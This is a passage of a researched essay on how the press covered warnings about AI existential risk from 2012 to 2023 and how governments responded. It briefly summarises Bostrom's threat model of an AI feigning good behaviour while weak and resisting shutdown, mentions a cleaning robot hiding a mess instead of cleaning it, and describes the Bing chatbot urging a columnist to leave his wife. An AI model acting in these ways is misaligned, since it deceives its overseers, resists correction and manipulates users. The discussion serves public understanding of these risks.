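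Some outlets avoided robot imagery. Inquirer's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) covered the same announcement under a restrained headline. It was in a minority, judging by a count in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a discussion on Less Wrong, an online forum where people had debated AI risk for years. Of 16 stories members had collected, eight had a *Terminator* picture and eleven mentioned the films in the text. Only *New Scientist* avoided the picture and any reference to Arnold Schwarzenegger or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*. Even a sober article by Rees himself in the *Guardian* had a *Terminator* reference in its header. The sample is small and not random, but it leaves little doubt about the general tone.

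Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who then worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and later ran the Cambridge center, told the forum that the center's founders had deliberately staged a well-orchestrated "media splash". An earlier announcement in April had drawn so little notice that the person who started the discussion had never heard of the center. Ó hÉigeartaigh was unimpressed by the *Sunday Times*, whose reporter had mixed his own more controversial opinions into the story, but he was glad that the term "existential risk" was getting out at all.

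### A small wave

The forum counted 119 news sources within about two days of the announcement. That number is less impressive than it sounds, because Google News lists outlets all over the world and many of them were probably reprinting the same agency report.

On June 8, 2023, Nerlich searched the Nexis news database for articles containing "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, and about 200 in British newspapers. The British articles span sixteen years, including the busy spring of 2023, and average only about a dozen a year across the British press. The English-language total did not begin to climb noticeably until around 2017, so the 2012 coverage barely shows up on this measure.

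Nerlich's search probably missed some of the most sensational coverage, because a tabloid story about killer robots at Cambridge would not appear unless it also used the phrase "existential risk". The search could also mistakenly count a business story about AI as an existential risk to a company. Nerlich gives no yearly totals for Britain and does not adjust for how much the newspapers printed overall. A fairer count might well show a sharper peak in November 2012, but the peak would have to be very sharp to rival later coverage.

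The wave produced few articles, but it gave journalists a phrase to use and a source to contact. Nerlich still treats 2012 as the year that put existential risk "on the media map" in Britain, and found that Rees and the center dominated the discussion there for some time afterwards.

### Who laughed

Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, thought the robot pictures would do harm. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, he argued that people use surface features to judge whether an idea is worth considering, and that anything linked to a silly idea starts to look silly too. Journalists illustrate a story with images their readers already know, copy one another, and form their own impressions from the resulting coverage. Research on AI risk therefore becomes "the domain of boffins pondering terminators".

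Sandberg did not think quieter methods would work much better. A bland name such as "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions" would keep the tabloids away, but officials and grant committees would ignore it too. Approaching only important people would not help, because they have more to lose by looking foolish. He preferred to build a reputation for good sense and lead people to the conclusion one step at a time, which he admitted might take a lifetime.

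Some readers did react as he feared. In *Robot uprising to be studied*, a column in a Canadian local newspaper, Hill cited the BBC story, accepted three of the center's four dangers as perfectly reasonable, and wondered whether the remaining one was "mildly paranoid" or worse. *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, published in The Hooded Utilitarian, is an open letter from an English professor who studies superheroes and was delighted to find people "willing to look sillier than me".

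Neither of them had any influence over policy. No minister, committee or funding body seems to have cited the *Terminator* headlines as a reason to ignore the center, though they may have thought it without saying so. But the subject had an image problem before any of these stories appeared. Price said in the week of the announcement that AI risk "tends to be regarded as a flakey concern", according to Newshub's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*, and people who worried about AI had been warning one another for years not to reason from films. The headlines probably reinforced a prejudice that most officials already held.

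### The poor record of AI forecasts

A better reason for doubt was the record of people who predicted when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. They worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute, so this criticism came from within the small group warning about AI risk.

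Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave some indication of when AI would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range. The forecasts varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Forecasters most often said 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were writing. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had clustered in much the same way as those still open. Armstrong and Sotala thought this was to be expected, because experts develop good judgment when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever had that chance.

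Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts did no better than amateurs, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters again, 27 percent of predictions by AI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54 percent among researchers working specifically on human-level AI and 47 percent among futurists. The groups did differ, although all three still favored that range.

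For policy credibility, it matters that the failed forecasts were about when the technology would arrive, not about human extinction, and that Price, Rees and Tallinn had not made them. Many came from enthusiasts. Still, an official who remembered decades of broken promises about thinking machines had fair reason to doubt that the danger was near. Skeptics soon used the study to argue that everyone was just guessing. That is a good reason not to plan around a particular date, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk, because forecasters who cannot say when something will happen also cannot say that it is far off.

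### What was left after the headlines

When the headlines appeared, the center had no staff, no premises and no long-term money. Nine months later, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* reported that Tallinn was paying the start-up costs himself and that Stephen Hawking and several other prominent academics had joined the advisory board. The founders and the Oxford institute had asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year program. Their bid passed two rounds, but CSER later announced that the bid had failed in the final round despite ranking highly.

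The first postdoctoral researchers therefore did not start until September 2015, almost three years after the announcement. A three-year grant, described in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, began the following month. According to CSER's *About us*, the center grew to a full-time team of fourteen and in 2016 helped launch a £10 million institute on the future of intelligence. The center is still part of the university.

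CSER also reports that governments in Europe, Asia and America have asked for its expertise. The only example it describes is a set of Vatican workshops that contributed to the Pope's encyclical on climate change, so this is better evidence that officials trusted the center than that they trusted its warnings about AI.

The center's link to Parliament was Rees, who had sat in the House of Lords since 2005. In the 2012 forum discussion, one member was pleased to find a national legislator who worried about existential risk, but guessed that Rees would probably not use his position to do much about it. About a decade later Rees helped write a Lords report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, which covered many kinds of disaster. He never made AI his main concern, and in 2022 he told the *Sunday Telegraph* that we were "more likely to suffer from human stupidity than artificial intelligence".

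### Fame or standing?

The founders' standing predated the headlines and helps to explain them, so the headlines may not deserve all the credit for what followed. Bostrom's institute and the Singularity Institute had been giving similar warnings for years without attracting nearly as much attention. As Sandberg pointed out, "staid old Cambridge" worrying about wild future threats makes a good story. Newspapers would have been much less interested in the same proposal from three unknown people.

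The money also owed little to the coverage. Tallinn was a founder, so he didn't need press coverage to persuade him. The European Research Council turned the center down just over a year after the publicity. The large grant began in 2015, after a second and bigger wave of attention that included Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Publicity may have helped to recruit advisers such as Hawking, but the university had mentioned in its original announcement that well-known figures were already signing up. Rees's seat in the Lords did not depend on the coverage.

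The coverage did more to spread the term "existential risk" and to make Rees the person British reporters called about it. Price later told an interviewer for the Templeton foundation that his 2012 prediction about intelligence escaping biology had become "a lot less controversial" within four or five years. He did not say why, but rapid advances in machine learning during those years probably changed more minds than the newspapers did.

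The *Terminator* pictures probably did not badly damage the center, since its grant application ranked highly only months later. But its founders included a former president of the Royal Society and a Cambridge professor, whose reputations could withstand a week of ridicule. The same headlines might have done more harm to a young researcher without their standing.

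## The 2014–15 wave: famous names, new money and a skeptical official response

In 2014, people far more famous than the Cambridge center's founders took up the warning. On May 1, the Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, an article by Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The newspaper named only Hawking in the headline, although Russell had co-written a leading AI textbook and knew the subject best. Three of the four scientists sat on the Cambridge center's advisory board (Moss, 2014), so the 2012 wave probably helped start this one.

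The four opened with *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas. They argued that no law of physics prevents a machine from outthinking a human brain, and that building one would be the biggest event in history and possibly the last. They said that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, people would not just reply "OK, call us when you get here", yet the world was treating AI in roughly that way. The scientists gave no date for the danger and mainly wanted more research.

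Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Bostrom argued that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable machine could pursue a goal that is worthless to people. More resources would help it reach almost any goal, and being switched off would get in the way. It would therefore have reason to behave well while it was weak and turn on its makers once they could no longer stop it, so good behavior in tests would prove little. If it also set off the intelligence explosion that Good had described, all this might happen too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. Many critics doubted that it would happen so fast, and argued that people could notice and fix problems if progress were gradual. Bostrom did not predict a date, but cited surveys in which the typical expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040.

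Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". When an audience member at MIT asked him about AI in October, he said that "if I were to guess", it was "probably" our biggest existential threat, and that he increasingly favored some regulatory oversight, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He also said "we are summoning the demon", which Kedmey (2014) used in the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. Press coverage tended to leave out "if I were to guess" and "probably", as International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* did.

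In December, when a BBC interviewer asked about new software that helped him speak, Hawking replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of a chatbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time". AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) compared Hawking's scenario to the *Terminator* films. The two best-known remarks of the wave were both answers to questions, and neither man had ever done research on AI.

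### Two letters that became one story

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit that Tegmark and Tallinn had helped to found the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico. The institute then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which called for research on how to get the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls" and did not mention extinction. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the first 70 or so signatories included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, all three founders of DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and the president of the field's main professional association. More than 11,000 people eventually signed.

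These names were the main novelty of 2015, because none of the Cambridge founders had been an AI researcher. That December the field's own *AI Magazine* printed the letter under the names of ten leading researchers (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). The press still made the letter sound more dramatic. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* presented it as a response to fears of AI "developing beyond human control".

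In July the institute released another letter, signed by more than 1,000 people, asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. The signatories thought such weapons were only years away and might become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles. These weapons would be dangerous even without superhuman intelligence, and even if they did exactly what their owners wanted.

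Press coverage soon mixed autonomous weapons with loss of control over AI. Days after the weapons letter, *The Times* was again printing Musk's phrase about our "biggest existential threat". Nerlich's summary of the British coverage misdates the weapons letter to the start of 2015, when the other letter came out, and goes straight on to Hawking's remark about the end of the human race. Journalists were not solely to blame. Hawking and Musk had signed both letters, and the four scientists of May 2014 had moved from autonomous weapons to loss of control within a few sentences. But the signatories called for a treaty in one letter and research money in the other. A minister who skimmed the coverage might have concluded that scientists wanted to ban autonomous weapons to stop them from rebelling.

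### Grants, OpenAI and a new research field

Musk announced a $10 million donation on January 15, 2015, for the research that the January letter had called for, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. By July the Future of Life Institute had awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge program on AI strategy and policy. Other grants funded technical work, such as systems that learn what people value or can explain their decisions.

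In December 2015 Musk, the investor Sam Altman and several others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. They promised to share its research and develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In February of that year, Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

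Some people who fear AI could cause human extinction consider OpenAI the worst result of the wave. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about the danger since the early 2000s, later wrote that OpenAI's launch had wrecked a growing spirit of cooperation among AI developers. If he is right, warnings about a dangerous technology led to another well-funded competitor in the race to build it. But OpenAI also employed some of the researchers who did the most to make the danger an ordinary subject of scientific research.

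In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set extreme scenarios aside and wrote about a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. At a major machine learning conference that year, Russell's group presented a paper on machines that have to work out what a person wants. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind researchers trained a system by having people choose the better of two short video clips of its behavior. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT.

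Other critics thought the attention itself did harm. The researcher Kate Crawford argued in the *New York Times* in 2016 that worrying about superintelligence distracted people from the discrimination that existing systems were causing. Her complaint is fair as applied to press coverage, but it applies less well to the research, since a system that exploits loopholes in its instructions is a problem at any level of intelligence.

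The headlines were only partly responsible for these results. Musk had been talking to AI researchers and reading Bostrom, so he didn't need newspapers to persuade him. Machine learning was also improving quickly, which gave safety researchers real systems to study. The January letter probably mattered more to young scientists than any headline, because it showed that DeepMind's founders took the subject seriously.

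### Overpopulation on Mars

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell later answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

In January 2016, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, and singled out Musk and Hawking. The Luddite label suited Musk poorly, since he had helped found an AI laboratory the month before.

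The more serious replies came that autumn. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a long-term Stanford project that Horvitz started. In September, its first expert panel reported that it had found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and contrasted this with "the more fantastic predictions" in the popular press. The panel also thought that trying to regulate AI in general would be a mistake.

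In October 2016 a White House committee published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee agreed with industry experts that machines with general, human-like intelligence were at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified, which were to address the safety, security and privacy problems of existing systems and fund longer-term research. It also wanted officials to watch for signs of faster progress. A research plan released at the same time included long-term safety in the research that federal agencies should support.

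The wave brought the subject into an official report at this level for the first time, but the officials decided not to act on it. Their main reason was timing, so they could reconsider if the experts changed their minds. The AI100 panel's remark about the press comes closest to showing that sensational coverage did damage. But the panel was criticizing popular predictions, and several prominent AI researchers had by then signed the January letter without losing their standing.

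### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid readers marked each paragraph for optimism or pessimism and for particular hopes and fears. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s. Yet optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

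The figures on loss of control rest on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a paragraph counted if just one of the three readers saw the fear in it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another topic, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs had been marked wrongly. Reddit posts over five years show a similar trend, which makes the rise more believable.

Coverage of AI in general had taken off in late 2009, well before Hawking's and Musk's warnings in 2014. Fast and Horvitz mention progress in machine learning and a front-page story about an earlier expert meeting, which Horvitz had helped lead, on AI's long-term future. The study ends too early to show whether fear of losing control later subsided.

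### The quiet years

The warnings continued after 2016. Musk told American governors in July 2017 that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization. Nerlich found that Musk's name appeared more often in British newspapers from 2015 on. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, far higher than his figure for climate change.

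But politicians were mostly dealing with harms that people could already point to. ProPublica reported in 2016 that software used in American courts was more likely to wrongly label black defendants than white defendants as future reoffenders. In 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Workers were hearing that robots would take their jobs. The AI law that the European Commission proposed in 2021 concentrated on uses such as hiring, credit and policing. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) covered discrimination, privacy and people's right to an explanation, but not extinction.

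Concern about advanced AI continued to appear in a few government documents. In its 2021 national AI strategy, the British government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a very capable system whose goals conflict with ours. The statement committed ministers to very little, but it would have been surprising in 2012.

### GPT-2 and the model "too dangerous to release"

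On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word using text from 8 million web pages. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a fluent news story with an invented biologist. *OpenAI's GPT-2* (KDnuggets, 2019), by a former OpenAI intern, shows why this impressed people in the field. In late 2016, the intern had searched through the output of an earlier kind of system for a single sentence that sounded plausible.

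OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that the company would release only a much smaller version of GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications". It listed misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and expected that others could reproduce the work. It did not call GPT-2 too dangerous to release or mention human extinction.

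Headline writers were less careful. Cockburn (2019) quoted some of OpenAI's cautious wording under the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, which OpenAI's researchers had not written. The World Economic Forum's *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous* (2019) carried a photograph of a humanoid robot, although the system only generated text. The digital rights group EFF found a story titled "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

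OpenAI was partly responsible. It had briefed selected journalists in advance and let some of them try the full model, which outside researchers could not use. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* also blames OpenAI's email to reporters. Half of the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, so reporters could easily mistake the general worry for a finding about this model.

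Many researchers were scornful. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, critics accused OpenAI of a media stunt. EFF objected more substantially that OpenAI had listed risks without rigorously assessing any of them, and that outsiders could not do so without the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the full model, arguing that fake text had never been so easy to produce.

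OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. By then, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. In one study, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although some of the GPT-2 samples were hand-picked. Other researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But when OpenAI released the full version in November, its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

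OpenAI still had access to policymakers in Washington after the mockery. Its policy director, Jack Clark, testified to Congress about synthetic media in June 2019, four months after the headlines.

Clark wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* in 2024 that every misuse OpenAI had listed had happened, but mostly years later, with much better models, and less seriously than he had expected. The most disruptive use so far was one OpenAI had not listed, mass-producing low-grade web pages for money. He suspected that withholding the model had encouraged others to copy it, partly to prove OpenAI wrong. He still wanted governments to monitor AI's abilities, but the episode had made him wary of stricter proposals such as licenses for developers. The false alarm may have reduced support for those proposals more inside the AI companies than in Congress.

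Critics still bring up GPT-2. In April 2026 Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to defensive security work. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reminded readers that OpenAI had once declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" and that "the industry rolled its eyes." When Anthropic later began selling a version with added safeguards, Marcus complained in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that some of the same people were repeating an old routine, and he called OpenAI's original announcement the "too dangerous to release" post. As with the global cooling story of 1975, people remember the headline and blame the researchers for it.

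In 2026 Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had offered, so the memory did not settle the argument. Anthropic's model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The Decoder quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought calling a model too dangerous was "a great way to build buzz" but expected the caution was justified this time.

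## The 2023 wave: how the warnings spread and what governments did

Few people could try the full version of GPT-2 while newspapers were calling it dangerous. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, free to anyone with a web browser, and it had over a million users within days, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. At first journalists wrote mainly about students cheating and artists' copyright. The tone changed in February 2023, when the *New York Times* published a conversation in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot produced messages about wanting to be alive and urged a columnist to leave his wife.

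### From a six-month pause to a single sentence

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in mid-March. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2015 letters, published another. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. The signatories warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace us, but did not mention extinction. Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, were among the first to sign, and more than 31,000 people eventually did.

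No laboratory paused. Musk had registered an AI company of his own, xAI, earlier that month, which made his motives easy to question.

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* on March 29, the day the letter came out, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Fox News reprinted that passage in *White House responds to concerns about AI development*.

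The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News read those words to President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and asked whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter from the room and from Jean-Pierre, who thanked Doocy "for the drama". Another reporter then returned to the case of an American journalist whom Russia had arrested, calling it "a little more serious topic".

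This was open ridicule at the White House of a warning about extinction, but it was directed at Yudkowsky's prediction rather than the pause letter. When Doocy had asked about the letter a minute earlier, Jean-Pierre answered soberly that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed a number of the letter's concerns and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. She gave the same answer about Yudkowsky once the laughter stopped.

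Some people who shared Yudkowsky's fears had worried about how the article would be received. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), one reader expected it to damage their credibility with people who were sympathetic but still wanted to use AI. Another foresaw a "boy who cried wolf" problem if a few years passed and nothing very bad happened. A third sent the article to four friends outside the field. One friend thought it made sense to slow AI development drastically, while another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought.

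On May 1 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. He said he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, and no longer thought so. In 2016 the White House had set superintelligence aside mainly because experts believed it was decades off, so a change of mind by someone of Hinton's standing gave officials a reason to reconsider.

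Then, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a 22-word statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LeCun had not.

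Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and what to do about them. He said a menu of 30 proposals "dilutes the message". Altman could sign even though, as Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, he had criticized the March letter for lacking technical detail about where to pause. Yudkowsky could sign too. He told Fast Company, in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*, that the sentence sounds true both to people who think the problem is more or less under control and to people who expect AI to kill everyone by default.

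The center also wanted to make the subject easier to raise. The preamble to its statement said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and was more than twice as long as the statement itself, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on Less Wrong, expressed the hope of moving those risks further into the Overton window.

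The statement gave no date or probability, so no deadline could pass and prove it wrong, but it also gave ministers no guidance on what to do. Meyer thought it suited the AI companies because it made their products sound powerful without limiting what they could do next.

### How much of the coverage was about extinction

*Time* put "The End of Humanity" on the cover of its June 12 issue. Supporters and critics of the warnings both came to believe that extinction had taken over the debate. In "2023: The Year of AI Panic", published in Techdirt, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt quotes the effective altruist Robert Wiblin saying that fears of extinction had "largely won the public debate". Weiss-Blatt, who disliked this outcome, wrote that the idea of extinction by AI had taken over the AI industry, press coverage and regulation.

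*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) suggests that most news articles about AI did not describe danger, even after ChatGPT's release. The study covers 5,846 articles that 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites published in the six months before the release and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Software labeled the kinds of situation described in each sentence about AI, such as someone giving a warning or something being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 38 to 45 percent.

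Two readers also classified 200 danger-related sentences from each period. In the sample from before ChatGPT's release, one reader found 21 sentences about extinction or another danger to humanity as a whole, and the other found 23. In the later sample they found 33 and 35, about one in six. Vague or unspecified dangers were much more common. Scaled up to the whole collection, these counts suggest that roughly 3 percent of the sentences about AI after ChatGPT's release mentioned threats to humanity.

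The rise from about 11 to 17 percent of danger sentences could be due to chance, given such small samples, but the growth in volume could not. The number of danger-related labels grew more than ninefold, so regular readers of these sites would have seen far more warnings about extinction even if the share had stayed the same. This may explain why people on both sides thought the subject was everywhere.

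The study's data end on May 31, the day after the extinction statement, so they miss most of the reaction to it. The study also leaves out paywalled newspapers, including the *New York Times*.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, covered a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024. They used a language model to sort the harms reported in 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. In the American articles, 37 percent reported social, economic or environmental harm and 31 percent reported deliberate misuse. Only 20 percent reported problems with the safety or limitations of AI systems, a category that includes both extinction and unreliable chatbots. Extinction must therefore account for less than 20 percent of the American articles that reported any harm, and probably far less.

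Within that category, right-leaning American outlets focused on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote more about unreliable systems. By contrast, conservative outlets had tended to play down the danger of climate change.

Television seems to have treated AI largely as a business story. The Columbia Journalism Review found that stations began covering chatbots almost daily in early 2023, and that the business channel CNBC ran the most stories. CNN and Fox News gave ChatGPT more time than MSNBC did. These counts cover chatbots in general, so they do not measure how often anyone on television mentioned extinction.

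### Critics and signatories

Andrew Ng had compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A week after the statement, he wrote in *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023) that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He feared that regulators who spent time on remote scenarios would neglect privacy, transparency and competition, areas where new rules would be less convenient for technology companies. He also said he felt obliged to keep an open mind, and arranged to talk to people who disagreed with him.

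Other critics suspected the signatories' motives. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why anyone would release and keep improving a technology they feared so much. The article quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who thought "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, bias and energy use. In October Ng similarly accused big technology companies of spreading the fear of extinction to bring about heavy regulation that would hold back competitors. Hinton replied that his departure from Google did not fit this theory.

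Goudarzi's question is hard for the executives to answer, because they stood to gain from seeming both powerful and responsible. It applies much less to Hinton and Bengio, who were not running AI companies. Weiss-Blatt's complaint about money has similar limits. By her count, effective altruist organizations had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014, and one of them, Open Philanthropy, supplied over 90 percent of the Center for AI Safety's funds. This helps explain who could afford to organize a statement, but not why so many leading researchers signed it.

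In late June an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, and that the debate was letting company executives and technologists dominate decisions about regulation while leaving out the people AI already affects. The second point fairly describes 2023. The heads of AI companies met Biden and the British prime minister that May, and few people whom algorithms had wrongly accused or turned down had such access.

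The signatories mostly answered that governments could deal with both kinds of danger. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks said the industry and governments had to face the threat to human existence while also dealing with misuse and misinformation. He compared AI to pandemics, which the public had ignored until COVID-19. The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed despite the risk of drawing attention away from climate change. He told Meyer that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier, and that he hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time. Researchers have since tested in experiments whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

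John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin*, said in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) that the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously and begin managing the technology.

### Britain and the Bletchley summit

Britain changed direction most visibly. On March 29, the same day as the pause letter, its government published a policy paper promising a "pro-innovation" approach and no new AI law for the time being. Earlier that month, ministers had announced a taskforce on large AI models, mainly to help Britain develop its own.

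On May 24 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. When the extinction statement came out six days later, Sunak said he wanted people to know that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. In June he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. He chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had called in an April essay for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI".

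In a speech on October 26, Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full. He said people did not need to lose sleep over this risk now and that some experts thought it would never happen. He also announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind, to test new models for dangerous abilities. The taskforce became that institute.

On November 1 and 2, officials from the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park. They all endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not include the word "extinction". The British government also commissioned Bengio to chair an international report on the science of AI safety.

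Within seven months, the British government had hired, quoted and commissioned people who had given the warnings, which is strong evidence of their policy credibility. They had some luck, because Sunak was looking for a subject on which Britain could lead after leaving the EU, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Sunak would probably have done something about AI anyway, and the taskforce already existed, but the warnings seem to have turned a program for building AI into one for testing it.

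### The American executive order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, two days before the summit. It required companies training the largest models, those using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. Much of the rest dealt with discrimination, privacy, fraud, workers' rights and visas for skilled immigrants. The order did not mention extinction, but it defined potentially dangerous models to include those that could evade human control through deception.

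Much of this was under way before the warnings. The White House had published its blueprint in October 2022. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, released a voluntary guide to managing AI risks that Congress had ordered years before. The "comprehensive process" that Jean-Pierre mentioned in March led seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, to promise in July that they would let outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities before release.

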